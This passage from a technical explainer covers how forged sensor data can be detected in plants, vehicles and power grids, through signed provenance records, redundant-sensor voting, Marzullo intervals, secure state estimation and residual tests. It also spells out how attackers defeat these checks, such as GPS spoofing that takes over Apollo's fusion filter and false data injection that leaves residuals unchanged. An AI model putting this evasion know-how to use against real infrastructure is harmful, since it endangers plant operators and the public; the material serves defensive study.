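Another Galileo service should authenticate the distances as well. Internal tests began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) set a target of encrypting the necessary signal on all the satellites during 2026. In Fernandez-Hernandez's timeline, the first public service comes after 2027. OSNMA does not yet cover GPS, so a receiver that combines the two systems still takes in unauthenticated data. Simon's *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (2026) lists GPS messages and protection against quantum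 computers among the planned additions.

### Valid, broken and absent records

When a reading reaches the tank's controller, its provenance record may be valid, broken or absent. These are different kinds of evidence, and software that labels readings only "verified" or "not verified" loses information.

| Record | What it establishes | Forgeries that fit | Honest explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
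| Valid | The registered key signed this value, which has not changed since | Deceived sensor, compromised device, stolen key | An ordinary true reading |
| Broken | The value, signature and registered key do not match | Value changed after signing, impostor using another key | Unit conversion, replaced sensor that nobody registered |
| Absent | Nothing about the origin | Invented reading, altered reading with its signature removed | Old sensor, software that drops extra fields, gateway fault |

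A broken provenance record usually deserves more suspicion than a missing one, because in a well-run plant it has few innocent causes, and engineers can test for many of them. If the signature matches the value in metres but not in centimetres, the gateway probably converted the units. If 200 sensors fail attestation the morning after a firmware update, someone probably forgot to add the new version to the approved list.

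An intruder who can't produce a valid signature may find it easier to remove the signature than to send a bad one. If the controller flags broken records but accepts unsigned readings, it will accept the forged data. The controller should therefore store a list of which sensors have keys and require a signature from each of them.

### How much a missing record is worth

Suppose a plant receives a million readings, of which 100 are forged, and none of the forged readings has a record. If 5% of the 999,900 genuine readings (49,995) also lack a record, because of old equipment or faults, then 50,095 readings have no record and only 0.2% of those are forged. An operator who investigated them all would find about 500 false alarms for each forgery.

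| Honest readings without a record | Honest readings missing a record, per million received | Forged readings among them | Chance that a missing record means forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If *f* is the share of readings that are forged and *h* is the share of honest readings without a record, the chance that a reading without a record is forged is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *h*). This chance reaches 50% when *h* is about equal to *f*. A missing record is therefore strong evidence of forgery only when honest readings without a record are about as rare as forged readings, which requires nearly all honest readings to have a record.

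A plant won't know its true forgery rate, which may be zero for years and then 100% for one sensor during an attack. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much a missing record should change an operator's estimate. A missing record multiplies the odds of forgery by 20 if 5% of genuine readings lack one, and by 10,000 if only 0.01% do.

The assumption that every forged reading lacks a record is optimistic, because a compromised device can sign forged readings correctly. If half the forgeries came from such devices, then with honest gaps at 0.01%, the chance that a missing record means forgery would fall from 50% to 33%. A valid record would also no longer rule out forgery. About 1 in 20,000 readings with valid records would be forged, half the rate of 1 in 10,000 among all readings.

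A plant-wide average can also hide large differences between sensors. An average of 5% missing records might mean that one sensor in 20 is too old to sign its readings, while the other 19 almost never miss one. A missing record from the old sensor is then no evidence of a problem, but one from a newer sensor is strong evidence. Plants should therefore count gaps separately for each device. They should not treat each gap in a run as independent evidence, because a single gateway fault can remove the records of a hundred readings.

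The NSA guidance treats missing metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies data, as a risk to integrity because people may misinterpret data without its context. It recommends checking that metadata is complete before training a model, but it doesn't treat a gap as proof of tampering.

### Objections to relying on provenance

A signature can make a false reading look more credible, as it would have for Stuxnet's recorded pressures. But it also narrows down where the forgery could have happened. If the tank's false 2.00 m has a valid signature from the sensor's own chip, investigators can set aside the network and the historian and start with the sensor.

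Hatami and colleagues argue that detecting fakes is not enough to secure AI-controlled equipment. They want designers to combine provenance with physical evidence, such as the trace that mains electricity leaves in a recording. They reason that generative models will keep producing better fakes, while a detector trained on older ones falls behind. A signature check doesn't have this weakness because its result doesn't depend on how realistic the value looks, but it does require the signing device to remain uncompromised.

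Stolen keys are a harder problem because the thief's signatures pass the same checks as the owner's. Giving each device its own key limits a theft to that device's readings, and the operator can revoke the key. The operator must then decide which older readings to keep. The date inside a signed reading doesn't help, because a thief can put any date in a message. An outside copy of the ledger can settle this, since readings that were already in it before the theft cannot be the thief's work. Revocation can start only after someone notices the theft, and it also takes time. Galileo can revoke keys through its own signal, and the European Union allows up to 30 hours to publish a notice to users.

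Many sensors are too old to sign their data. A Modbus instrument from the 1990s has nowhere to store a signing key, and replacing hundreds of them may cost more than the operator will spend. The operator can have a nearby gateway sign the data instead, which protects it from that point on. The record should state that the evidence begins at the gateway, or a reader may assume that it begins at the sensor.

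Signing adds data and delay, and the amounts depend heavily on the method. A conventional signature takes up about 64 bytes, or 5.5 megabytes a day for a sensor that signs once a second. The NSA guidance recommends signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which are much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main US standard, takes 2,420 bytes, or about 209 megabytes a day. Signing each minute's 60 readings as one batch reduces that to 3.5 megabytes, but the controller must then wait up to a minute before it can verify a reading. The tank level would rise 5 cm in that time, which is tolerable with a metre to spare.

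A relay that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds can't wait for a batch to be signed. It can instead use a code based on a key that the sender and receiver share, which is much faster to compute than a signature. But either of them could have produced the code, so it can't prove to an outside investigator which one did. Plants can use shared-key codes for immediate control and batched signatures for the permanent record.

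There is little published evidence on this overhead. Gopinath and colleagues found that studies of data-quality methods rarely measured memory use, energy use or communication load, and that only one industrial study reported end-to-end delay.

### The gap between provenance and live monitoring

Their review also suggests that researchers seldom connect provenance with monitoring a running system. Of its 27 studies, 11 covered runtime monitoring, which checks for inputs or predictions that a model has no good basis for, and seven covered source identity and provenance. Only one study covered both. Three studies dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates, and none covered a system's whole life, from data collection to operation and retraining.

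The separation matters because provenance could keep bad data out of what a monitor learns as normal. Suppose engineers plan to train the tank's monitor on a month of data that includes a week of frozen level readings. If the provenance ledger shows that someone changed the gateway's firmware at the start of that week, the engineers can leave the week out. But if the ledger isn't linked to the training process, they may never check it.

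The review's evidence that bad training data can blind a monitor comes from separate studies of parts of the process. In one, a simulation of aircraft hydraulic monitoring, drifting sensors reduced the share of faults the model caught from 91.1% to 78.3% over successive rounds of training. Removing the affected contributions recovered much of the loss. The simulation did not include an adversary, and Gopinath and colleagues say that no study has validated the whole chain from a bad source to a blinded monitor.

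The counts also need caution because one author selected and coded the studies, and the search required words such as "data quality" and "trustworthy", so it probably missed security research that uses other terms. The review also excluded pure security studies without evidence on data quality for AI. It is therefore a better guide to research on data quality than to what engineers know about signatures. The review still found a practical gap, since only one study described telling an operator that an input fell outside what the model had learned, and none tested how operators interpret or act on such evidence.

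The NSA guidance describes what a more connected system might look like, though mostly for training data. It recommends that organisations log the path data takes through an AI system in a signed, append-only ledger. They should sign the original data, and whoever changes it should sign the revision. Each lasting change should become a new entry with a description, so that the earlier version survives. Software should check the database's certificate before a training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the database for changes.

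Most of this guidance also applies to live readings, but its advice to use checksums and hashes to detect tampering in storage and transit needs care. An adversary can recalculate both, as with the tank's checksum, so the organisation has to sign the hash or keep it somewhere the adversary can't reach.

The guidance also suggests that gradual changes in a model's inputs or performance more likely indicate natural drift, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. That may be reasonable for a poisoned training set, but an adversary who falsifies a live reading can choose how quickly it changes. A water-level reading that falls a further centimetre below the true level each day looks like the product of an ageing sensor, and if the adversary controls the device that signs the readings, each one will have a valid provenance record.

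## How do redundant sources expose a forged reading?

An operator with a dipstick would catch a slowly drifting level reading even if every signature on it were valid, because the dipstick gives a second value for the same level. Redundant sources let software make that comparison continuously. How well this works depends on how many sources the plant has, how they differ, and whether one adversary can reach several of them.

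### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison uses identical sensors. If two level sensors of the same model report 2.40 m and 2.00 m, at least one is wrong. Their readings are easy to compare because they share units, timing and typical error, but the sensors also share weaknesses. For example, two GPS receivers on one ship will both pick up a spoofer's signal and report the same false position.

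Different kinds of sensor can measure the same thing. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank also gives the water level, because each metre of water adds about 9.8 kilopascals. A vehicle can check its satellite position against an inertial system, which measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to track movement from a known starting point. The inertial system doesn't use radio, so a GPS spoofer can't affect it, but its errors grow over time. An accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high puts the position off by 1.8 m after a minute and by roughly 180 m after ten. The comparison therefore exposes a sudden jump in the satellite position much better than a slow shift. A car can also compare its camera with its lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A camera shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so it can check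 only part of the lidar data.

Physical laws relate the readings of instruments that measure different quantities, such as the tank's flow meters and level sensor. When the flow readings imply a rise of 0.05 m a minute and the level sensor shows none, the mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause. An inlet meter that reads too high, an outlet meter that reads too low or a leak would each produce it. The pressure gauge helps narrow down the cause, provided only one thing is wrong.

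| What is wrong | Level sensor and pressure gauge | Level sensor and flow meters | Pressure gauge and flow meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Pressure gauge | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| A flow meter, or a leak | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

### How many sources a vote needs

If an adversary can forge at most *f* of a plant's sources, any *f* + 1 sources include at least one unforged source, so the readings disagree when the rest report something false. Two level sensors are enough to notice one forgery and three to notice two, but the operator still doesn't know which reading to believe.

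If up to *f* sources may be forged, a majority vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 sources to identify the honest value. At least *f* + 1 of them are then honest and agree with one another, so they outnumber the forged ones. With only 2*f* sources, the vote can tie. For example, if two sensors report 2.40 m and two report 2.00 m, either pair could be forged.

Both rules depend on *f*, which is an assumption about the adversary. If engineers install three sensors to withstand one forgery and the adversary controls two, the vote will reject the honest sensor.

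Real sensors never match exactly, so software needs a rule for what counts as agreement. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes one that doesn't require knowing the size of normal errors in advance. With three sensors and at most one under attack, the software measures how far the readings in each pair are from their average. For readings of 2.40, 2.41 and 2.00 m, the closest pair is 2.40 and 2.41, each half a centimetre from the average. Every pair includes at least one sensor that is not under attack, so a forged reading can be in the closest pair only if it is near a genuine one.

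### Marzullo's interval method

Another approach replaces each reading with an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, developed it for industrial control programs. With *n* sensors, of which at most *f* are faulty, the software returns the smallest interval that covers every region where at least *n* − *f* of the sensors' intervals overlap. The returned interval must contain the true value, because at least *n* − *f* sensors are working and all their intervals contain it.

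In this example, three level sensors are each accurate to within 0.10 m, and at most one is forged. Honest readings of 2.00 and 2.05 m give intervals of 1.90 to 2.10 m and 1.95 to 2.15 m. A forged reading of 2.60 m gives 2.50 to 2.70 m, which overlaps neither, so the estimated range is the overlap of the two honest intervals, 1.95 to 2.10 m. A forged reading of 2.20 m gives 2.10 to 2.30 m, which overlaps the second honest interval between 2.10 and 2.15 m. The estimated range then widens to 1.95 to 2.15 m, and its midpoint rises by 2.5 cm.

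The software can also reject the 2.60 m reading, because a sensor whose interval lies outside all the overlaps must be faulty, as *Functional Characterization of fault Tolernant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) explains. It has no such grounds for rejecting 2.20 m, so an adversary does better with a modest lie. The honest sensors still limit the effect of that lie, because every overlap of two intervals involves at least one of them, so no third reading can push the answer outside 1.90 to 2.15 m.

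Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the interval always contains the correct value. He still prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, because under Marzullo's rule a tiny change in one reading can make the answer jump. The later rule's answer runs from the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end of the intervals to the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end.

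| Forged reading | Marzullo's answer | Schmid and Schossmaier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m |
| 2.25 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m |
| 2.26 m | 1.95 to 2.10 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m |
| 2.60 m | 1.95 to 2.10 m | 1.95 to 2.15 m |

Between 2.25 and 2.26 m, the forged interval stops touching the second honest one, and the upper end of Marzullo's interval drops by 5 cm. The other rule stays steady, but it gives a wider interval when the forged reading is far from the true value.

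A range that contains the true value can still be too wide to use. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well when up to about a third of them, or three sensors, were faulty. A majority vote could in principle cope with four.

When several controllers each run their own vote, a compromised sensor can also send them different values. With the same two honest sensors, a forged 1.80 m gives one controller an interval of 1.90 to 2.10 m, while a forged 2.25 m gives another 1.95 to 2.15 m. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) studies the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can introduce in this way. If the controllers exchange the signed messages, they will find two different values under the same counter, which an honest sensor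 would never produce.

### Recovering the state of a changing system

The state of most plants consists of many changing quantities, and each sensor measures only part of it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many attacked sensors such a system can tolerate. They assumed that the state evolves by known linear equations, that honest sensors have no noise, and that the adversary controls a fixed set of sensors and can make them report anything.

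A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its state. Software can recover the state despite *s* attacked sensors only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state the condition in this form in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* and prove that it is also sufficient.

The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the vote. Suppose two different states, X and Y, would produce identical readings on all but 2*s* sensors. Divide those sensors into two groups of *s*. If the true state is X, an adversary who controls group one can make its readings match Y. If the true state is Y, an adversary who controls group two can make its readings match X. In both cases the controller receives the same data, with group one matching Y, group two matching X, and the remaining sensors fitting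 both, so no software can tell the two situations apart.

For identical level sensors, the condition reduces to the 2*f* + 1 rule. It becomes more informative when sensors differ. Suppose the tank has two level sensors and a meter for net flow, and the controller has to work out both the level and how fast it is rising. One level sensor reports 2.00 m, the other reports 2.40 m, and both readings rise by 0.05 m a minute, which matches the flow meter. The plant has three sensors and only one is forged, but nobody can tell which level is right. Without the two level sensors, the flow meter reveals the rate but never the level, so the system fails the test for *s* = 1. (The flow meters could act as a third source in the earlier comparison because the plant had a trusted starting level.)

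Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of attacked sensors a system can correct for is always less than half the total, and that almost all linear systems reach the largest whole number below half. "Almost all" here means roughly that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would reach that limit. The tank doesn't reach it because its flow meter gives no information about the level, and other real plants are likely to have similar gaps.

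Designers can sometimes close such a gap by changing the controller. Suppose a local controller with a trusted level reading slows the flow as the tank fills, so the level rises by 0.05 m a minute at 2.00 m but by only 0.01 m a minute at 2.40 m. If the flow meter reading corresponds to a rise of 0.01 m a minute, a supervisory system that receives all three readings can reject the level reading of 2.00 m. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems, designers can choose a feedback rule that gives the plant the maximum tolerance and still choose almost freely how quickly it settles. The method needs a protected local loop, so it suits a plant where the adversary can reach only the links to the supervisory system.

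Checking the condition on a large plant is slow. To establish that 100 sensors can withstand five attacks, engineers may have to test every way of removing ten, about 17 trillion combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) studies how hard such calculations are. Recovering the state is also hard in general, because the ideal method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. For identical sensors at a single moment, it gives the median, so readings of 2.40, 2.41 and 2.00 m yield 2.40 m. In other systems, it may correct fewer attacks than the ideal method.

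Noise weakens the guarantee. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the 2*s* condition concerns exact recovery in a noiseless system. In a real plant, the controller can at best estimate the state to within some margin, and a small enough forgery can go undetected within that margin.

### Why fusion is not a check

Fusion combines several sources into one estimate, while a check compares the sources and raises an alarm if they disagree. Software can fuse readings without checking them. For example, it can average 2.40, 2.41 and 2.00 m and report 2.27 m, which is plausible but 13 cm too low, without showing the operator that the sources disagree.

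Many vehicles combine position data with a Kalman filter rather than a simple average. The filter predicts the next position from the inertial sensors, then corrects the prediction with each satellite or lidar position. When the prediction is uncertain and the new measurement appears precise, the filter gives the measurement most of the weight. An outlier test rejects any measurement too far from the prediction.

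In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether combining data from several sensors protects self-driving cars against GPS spoofing. Their main target was the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GPS, lidar and inertial data and was already in use in Chinese robotaxis. They replayed recorded sensor data and searched for the sequence of false GPS positions that would move the software's position estimate furthest in ten seconds.

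Fusing GPS with lidar usually limited the effect of false GPS positions. On a four-minute recording from a real drive, in 76% of the periods tested, even the best attack failed to shift the estimated position by 0.895 m, the distance needed to leave a local road. Five lidar positions arrived between consecutive GPS positions and pulled the estimate back. But in 14% of the periods, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. The false GPS positions had moved the estimate so far that the outlier test rejected the genuine lidar positions. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

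In a simplified example with invented numbers, the GPS has a typical error of 0.2 m, the lidar has a typical error of 0.3 m, and the software rejects readings beyond the usual 95% limit. The adversary sends the largest GPS error that passes the test.

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's typical error before the attack | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Largest GPS error that passes | 0.44 m | 1.06 m |
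| Weight given to GPS | 20% | 86% |
| Shift in the estimate | 0.09 m | 0.91 m |
| Largest lidar disagreement allowed afterwards | 0.61 m | 0.69 m |
| Honest lidar reading | Accepted | Rejected |

The forged GPS reading reduces the filter's initially high uncertainty but leaves it with the wrong position, so the genuine lidar reading looks like the outlier. Comparing GPS and lidar directly would have caught the forgery, because at these error levels any gap above 0.71 m is suspicious. The outlier test missed it because it compares each new reading with an estimate that already includes the forged data.

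Normal sensor noise was enough to make the attack possible. In an artificial recording without noise, the best attack moved the position estimate by less than 8 cm. On real data, the take-over effect appeared mainly when the filter and the lidar software both had higher uncertainty than usual. Shen and colleagues built an attack called FusionRipper that waits for such a period. Given two minutes, it pushed the estimate far enough to send a car off the road at least 97% of the time, and far enough to put the car in the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time.

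Those figures are for the best attack settings on each of six recordings and assume an attacker who follows the car and tracks its position accurately. When the researchers chose the settings in advance by a more practical method, success fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The tests are six years old, so the rates may no longer apply, but any filter that tests new readings only against its own fused estimate has the same weakness.

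### Monitors that compare camera and lidar

Later vehicle researchers tried to add the missing check. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered an adversary who has tampered with a car's lidar, perhaps in the supply chain, and can change the distances it reports while keeping the format and timing of its messages correct. The car also has a camera, which the adversary can't tamper with.

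The camera gave only limited protection against false lidar data. One widely used tracking program relied on lidar for position, so the camera had little influence when the two disagreed. Large errors in the camera's detections barely changed the program's results, while half-metre errors in the lidar's detections badly degraded them. In a simulator, forged lidar data made Baidu's software brake hard for an object that didn't exist. In another run, old lidar data played in reverse caused a crash into a stopped car.

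Tracking software typically keeps a running score for each possible object. The score rises when a sensor detects the object and falls when a sensor that should detect it doesn't. Suppose each lidar detection adds 3 points and each camera miss subtracts 2.3, the penalty for a camera that normally detects 90% of objects. After ten frames, a phantom that appears only in the lidar data has a score of 7. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the object is real, so if the odds started even, a score of 7 means a 99.9% probability.

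Hallyburton and colleagues' disagreement monitor also keeps a separate score for each sensor, which reveals disagreements that the combined score hides. In this example, the lidar score would be 30 and the camera score −23, a gap wide enough for the monitor to mark the object as invalid.

The monitor can miss a forged distance because an ordinary camera detection is a flat box in an image. An adversary can move a real car's lidar points closer along the line of sight, and they will still line up with the box. The researchers' second design therefore also estimates distance from the camera image, tracks objects separately for each sensor, and then compares the tracks. They tested both designs on 36 scenes from one driving dataset and 135 from another. The table shows the share of scenes in each dataset where forged lidar data created a false danger.

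| Attack on lidar | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Replay | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Replay in reverse | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

Ordinary fusion sometimes did worse than lidar alone, so adding a sensor doesn't guarantee protection. Separate tracking did best against every attack in the table. But these figures don't cover the opposite danger, that the car misses a real object.

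An adversary can also erase a real object from the lidar data, and both new designs handle this badly. They can't tell an object added to one sensor's data from an object removed from the other's, so they discard any object the sensors disagree about as a phantom. On the smaller set of scenes, erasing objects caused ordinary fusion to miss an extra 0.06 objects per frame, compared with 0.42 for the monitor and 0.43 for separate tracking, which are close to the 0.49 for lidar alone. The monitor detected the disagreement, but discarding the object meant accepting the forged lidar data. Separate tracking also missed somewhat more real objects when there was no attack.

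### Sources that fail together

All these methods assume that one adversary can't corrupt more than a few sources. Five level sensors can outvote two forged readings, but that doesn't help if an intruder controls a gateway that all five share. Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on a sensor's communication link as an attack on the sensor, so *s* is 5 for that intruder and the system has no protection. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield had the same weakness.

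Redundant sensors can fail together more often from a small shared cause than from separate ones. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a bad firmware update, that figure rises to about 0.12%. Even this calculation underestimates the risk from an adversary, who will look for the shared cause instead of encountering it by chance.

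Engineers should count the separate things an adversary would have to compromise, rather than the sensors. Shared gateways, clocks, power supplies, maintenance accounts and signing keys reduce that number. Using different kinds of sensor helps against interference that affects only one kind, but not against an intruder in a device that handles all their data. That intruder could also choose level and flow readings that satisfy the physical law that relates them.

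### Innocent disagreement

Sources often disagree even when nobody is attacking. If one level reading arrives two minutes late while the tank is filling, it will be 0.10 m lower than an up-to-date reading. Sensors drift with age, and engineers calibrate them at different times. An object may be visible to a car's lidar but hidden from its camera.

Comparisons based on physical laws are especially sensitive to small errors that add up. If 2 cubic metres of water enter the tank each minute and the inlet meter reads 1% too high, the predicted level rises 12 cm an hour faster than the true level. Within a day the error would be almost as large as the tank is tall, so the software has to reset the prediction regularly. Resetting it from the level sensor gives the adversary a way to hide a forged reading. With a reset every two minutes, a frozen level reading never falls more than 0.10 m behind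 the prediction, which may be within the normal error. The software would have to track the small gaps across resets to notice that they are all in the same direction.

The alarm limit therefore involves a trade-off. The 95% limit common in Kalman filters rejects 5% of genuine readings even when the filter's assumptions are correct, or about three a minute from a GPS receiver that reports once a second. A filter can safely ignore a few readings, but an operator who received an attack warning each time would soon stop checking the warnings.

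You can't tell from a confirmed disagreement whether the cause is a fault or an attack. A level sensor with a stuck float produces the same residual as one that an adversary has frozen. Fawzi and colleagues explain that traditional methods for handling faults assume disturbances of limited size or with known probabilities, and an adversary has no reason to meet either condition. Many of those methods also calculate a separate residual for each type of failure, which means covering 1,350 combinations for 20 sensors with up to three under attack. Hallyburton and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes, and treat a flag from their monitor as a sign of either clutter or an attacker.

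Other evidence can help show whether a sensor is faulty or its readings are forged. A maintenance log may show that the sensor was due for replacement, while a failed attestation on the gateway suggests tampering. If every sensor behind one gateway changes at the same moment, investigators should start with the gateway. A wrong diagnosis can leave the adversary in place. If staff assume a fault and replace the tank's level sensor while an intruder controls the gateway, the controller will still receive false readings.

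## How can forged data agree with every other source?

An intruder who controls the tank's gateway can freeze the reported level at 2.00 m and report equal inflow and outflow. The level and flow readings then agree even though the tank is filling. Researchers have studied this kind of forgery most closely in power grids, where they have identified which combinations of false readings pass the operator's standard checks.

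### How a grid operator checks its readings

A power grid consists of lines that meet at junctions called buses. The grid's state is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Engineers can use the state to calculate the power on every line. But most meters measure power and voltage size, so the operator has to infer the state from those readings.

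The readings usually outnumber the unknowns. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulate a standard 14-bus test grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns. Every meter has some error, so no state fits all 72 readings exactly, and the software uses weighted least squares to look for the best fit. For each candidate state, it calculates what every meter should show and subtracts that from the actual reading. It divides each difference by the meter's typical error, squares the result and adds up the squares. The state with the smallest total, called *J*, becomes the estimate.

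The operator also raises an alarm when *J* is too large. If no readings are forged and the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, *J* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its mean is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, which is 45 for the 14-bus grid. *J* would then exceed 70 only about 1% of the time, so an operator who accepts that false alarm rate sets the limit at 70. A second common test checks each meter separately and raises an alarm if any residual is more than three times its expected size.

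In a smaller example, two pipes carry flows of 3 and 4 into a third, which therefore carries 7. Each pipe has a meter, so there are three readings and two unknowns.

| Reported readings | Estimated flows in the first two pipes | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 (true) | 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 7 | 4.33 and 3.33 | 4/3 |
| 5, 4, 9 | 5 and 4 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 7 | 5 and 2 | 0 |

In the second row, an adversary has changed only the first reading. The first two readings now add up to 9, but the third is still 7. Least squares spreads this gap of 2 evenly, leaving each meter with a residual of size 2/3, and the squared residuals sum to 4/3. Because all three residuals are the same size, the software can't identify which meter is wrong.

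The meters' accuracy determines whether the alarm sounds. With a typical error of 0.5, *J* is 5.3, which is above the 95% limit of 3.84 for one spare measurement. With a typical error of 1, *J* is 1.3 and the forged reading passes.

### A change that leaves the residual alone

In the third row, the adversary has also raised the third reading to 9. The false readings are now consistent with a pipe system that could exist, so the estimate moves to flows of 5 and 4 with no residual.

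In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that the methods used to find bad measurements in grid monitoring miss an adversary who knows the grid's configuration and can alter the right meters. Those methods could already find several bad measurements that interact, so they had seemed likely to catch malicious ones too. Liu and colleagues published a longer version under the same title in 2011.

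In a linear system, the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the state, *e* is the meters' error, and *H* is the table of numbers that converts a state into readings. For the pipes, the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The adversary chooses an error *c* to introduce into the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. They become *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, which is what untampered meters would give if the true state were *x* + *c*. The estimate therefore moves by *c*, and the residual does not change. In the pipe example, *c* is (2, 0) and *a* is (2, 0, 2).

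The attack leaves the residual unchanged even when it was not already zero. Suppose normal meter error makes the genuine readings 3.1, 3.9 and 7.3. The sum of squared residuals is 0.03. After the same attack the readings are 5.1, 3.9 and 9.3, and the sum is still 0.03. A stricter alarm limit can't help, because any limit that rejected the forged readings would also reject the genuine ones.

To detect *s* forged readings, the system only has to stay observable after any *s* sensors are removed, while Fawzi and colleagues require it to stay observable after any 2*s* are removed to correct them. Any two of the pipe meters are enough to calculate both flows, so one forged reading always leaves a nonzero residual. Two forged readings can go undetected because the one remaining meter isn't enough to calculate both flows.

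### Which meters to protect

An operator may be able to protect some meters from an adversary, for example with tamper-resistant hardware and a separate signed connection. Suppose the operator protects only the third pipe's meter, since it measures the total. The adversary can still forge the other two readings so that the three meters report 5, 2 and 7, as in the last row of the table. The total is right, but the split between the first two pipes is wrong.

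Protecting any two of the three meters prevents undetected forgery, because the two protected readings determine both flows and any change to the remaining reading contradicts them. In the algebra, the adversary needs a *c* that leaves every protected reading unchanged, and only *c* = 0 does.

The same rule means that fully protecting a large grid requires protecting many measurements. The operator needs at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns, so at least 27 of the 72 on the 14-bus grid. Hoque and colleagues also simulate a 118-bus grid with 235 unknowns and 700 measurements, where the minimum would be about a third of the measurements. The choice of measurements also matters, because two protected meters on the first pipe, for instance, would give no information about the second.

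Protecting only some of the meters still limits what an adversary can do. If the third meter is protected, the adversary can make flow appear to move from one pipe to the other, but can't change the reported total. An operator who can afford to protect only a few meters can therefore choose the ones that prevent the most damaging false estimates.

Phasor measurement units measure phase angles directly, which makes them seem a natural choice, but they depend on precise GPS time. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) describes an experiment in which false GPS signals shifted a unit's timestamps and its readings. On a grid that runs at 60 cycles a second, a clock error of 185 microseconds causes an angle error of 4°, which a signed connection wouldn't prevent.

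### Grids that are not linear

The *a* = *Hc* result is exact only for linear systems. The power on a real line depends on the product of two voltages and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. Engineers call the full equations the AC model and often replace them with a linear approximation, the DC model.

An adversary who uses the approximation makes small errors that the operator's AC estimator can detect. In Hoque and colleagues' 14-bus simulation, these attacks fell below the chi-squared limit only once the adversary knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. El Mrabet and Ranganathan also conclude that the nonlinear equations help the operator.

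They stop helping if the adversary knows the full equations and the current state. The adversary can then calculate what every meter would show in the false state and in the true one, and add the difference to each reading. Hoque and colleagues used this method to introduce a 4° error at one bus. *J* averaged 43.6 both before and after the attack, well under the limit of 70, and no meter's residual crossed its limit. On the 118-bus grid, *J* stayed at 417 against a limit of 539.

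If the voltage phase angles at the two ends of a line differ by 10°, an error that adds 4° to that difference raises the calculated power flow by about 39%.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, use geometry to explain the nonlinear case. They define the measurement manifold as the set of all error-free readings that some state of the grid could produce. For the three pipes, each set of readings is a point in three-dimensional space, and the manifold is the flat plane on which the third reading equals the sum of the first two. The point (5, 4, 7) lies about 1.15 from that plane, and the square of that distance is the 4/3 in the table. In an AC grid, the manifold is curved and has many more dimensions.

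The residual test measures how far the readings are from this surface but not where on it they are, so an adversary who moves them along the surface can change the estimate without raising an alarm. Xiao and Weng use this to define a detectability limit. Forged readings reach the limit, however the adversary produced them, if they fall within the alarm distance at least as often as honest readings are meant to. For a test with 5% false alarms, that is 95% of the time. Detectors that learn the surface from data and score each new reading by its distance from it have the same weakness.

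Xiao and Weng tested whether an adversary can stay near the surface without knowing the grid's equations. They trained a neural network on past measurements from six simulated grids with between 14 and 200 buses. They gave it the general form of the power-flow equations but not the electrical properties of any line. The simulations used real demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and a meter error of 2%.

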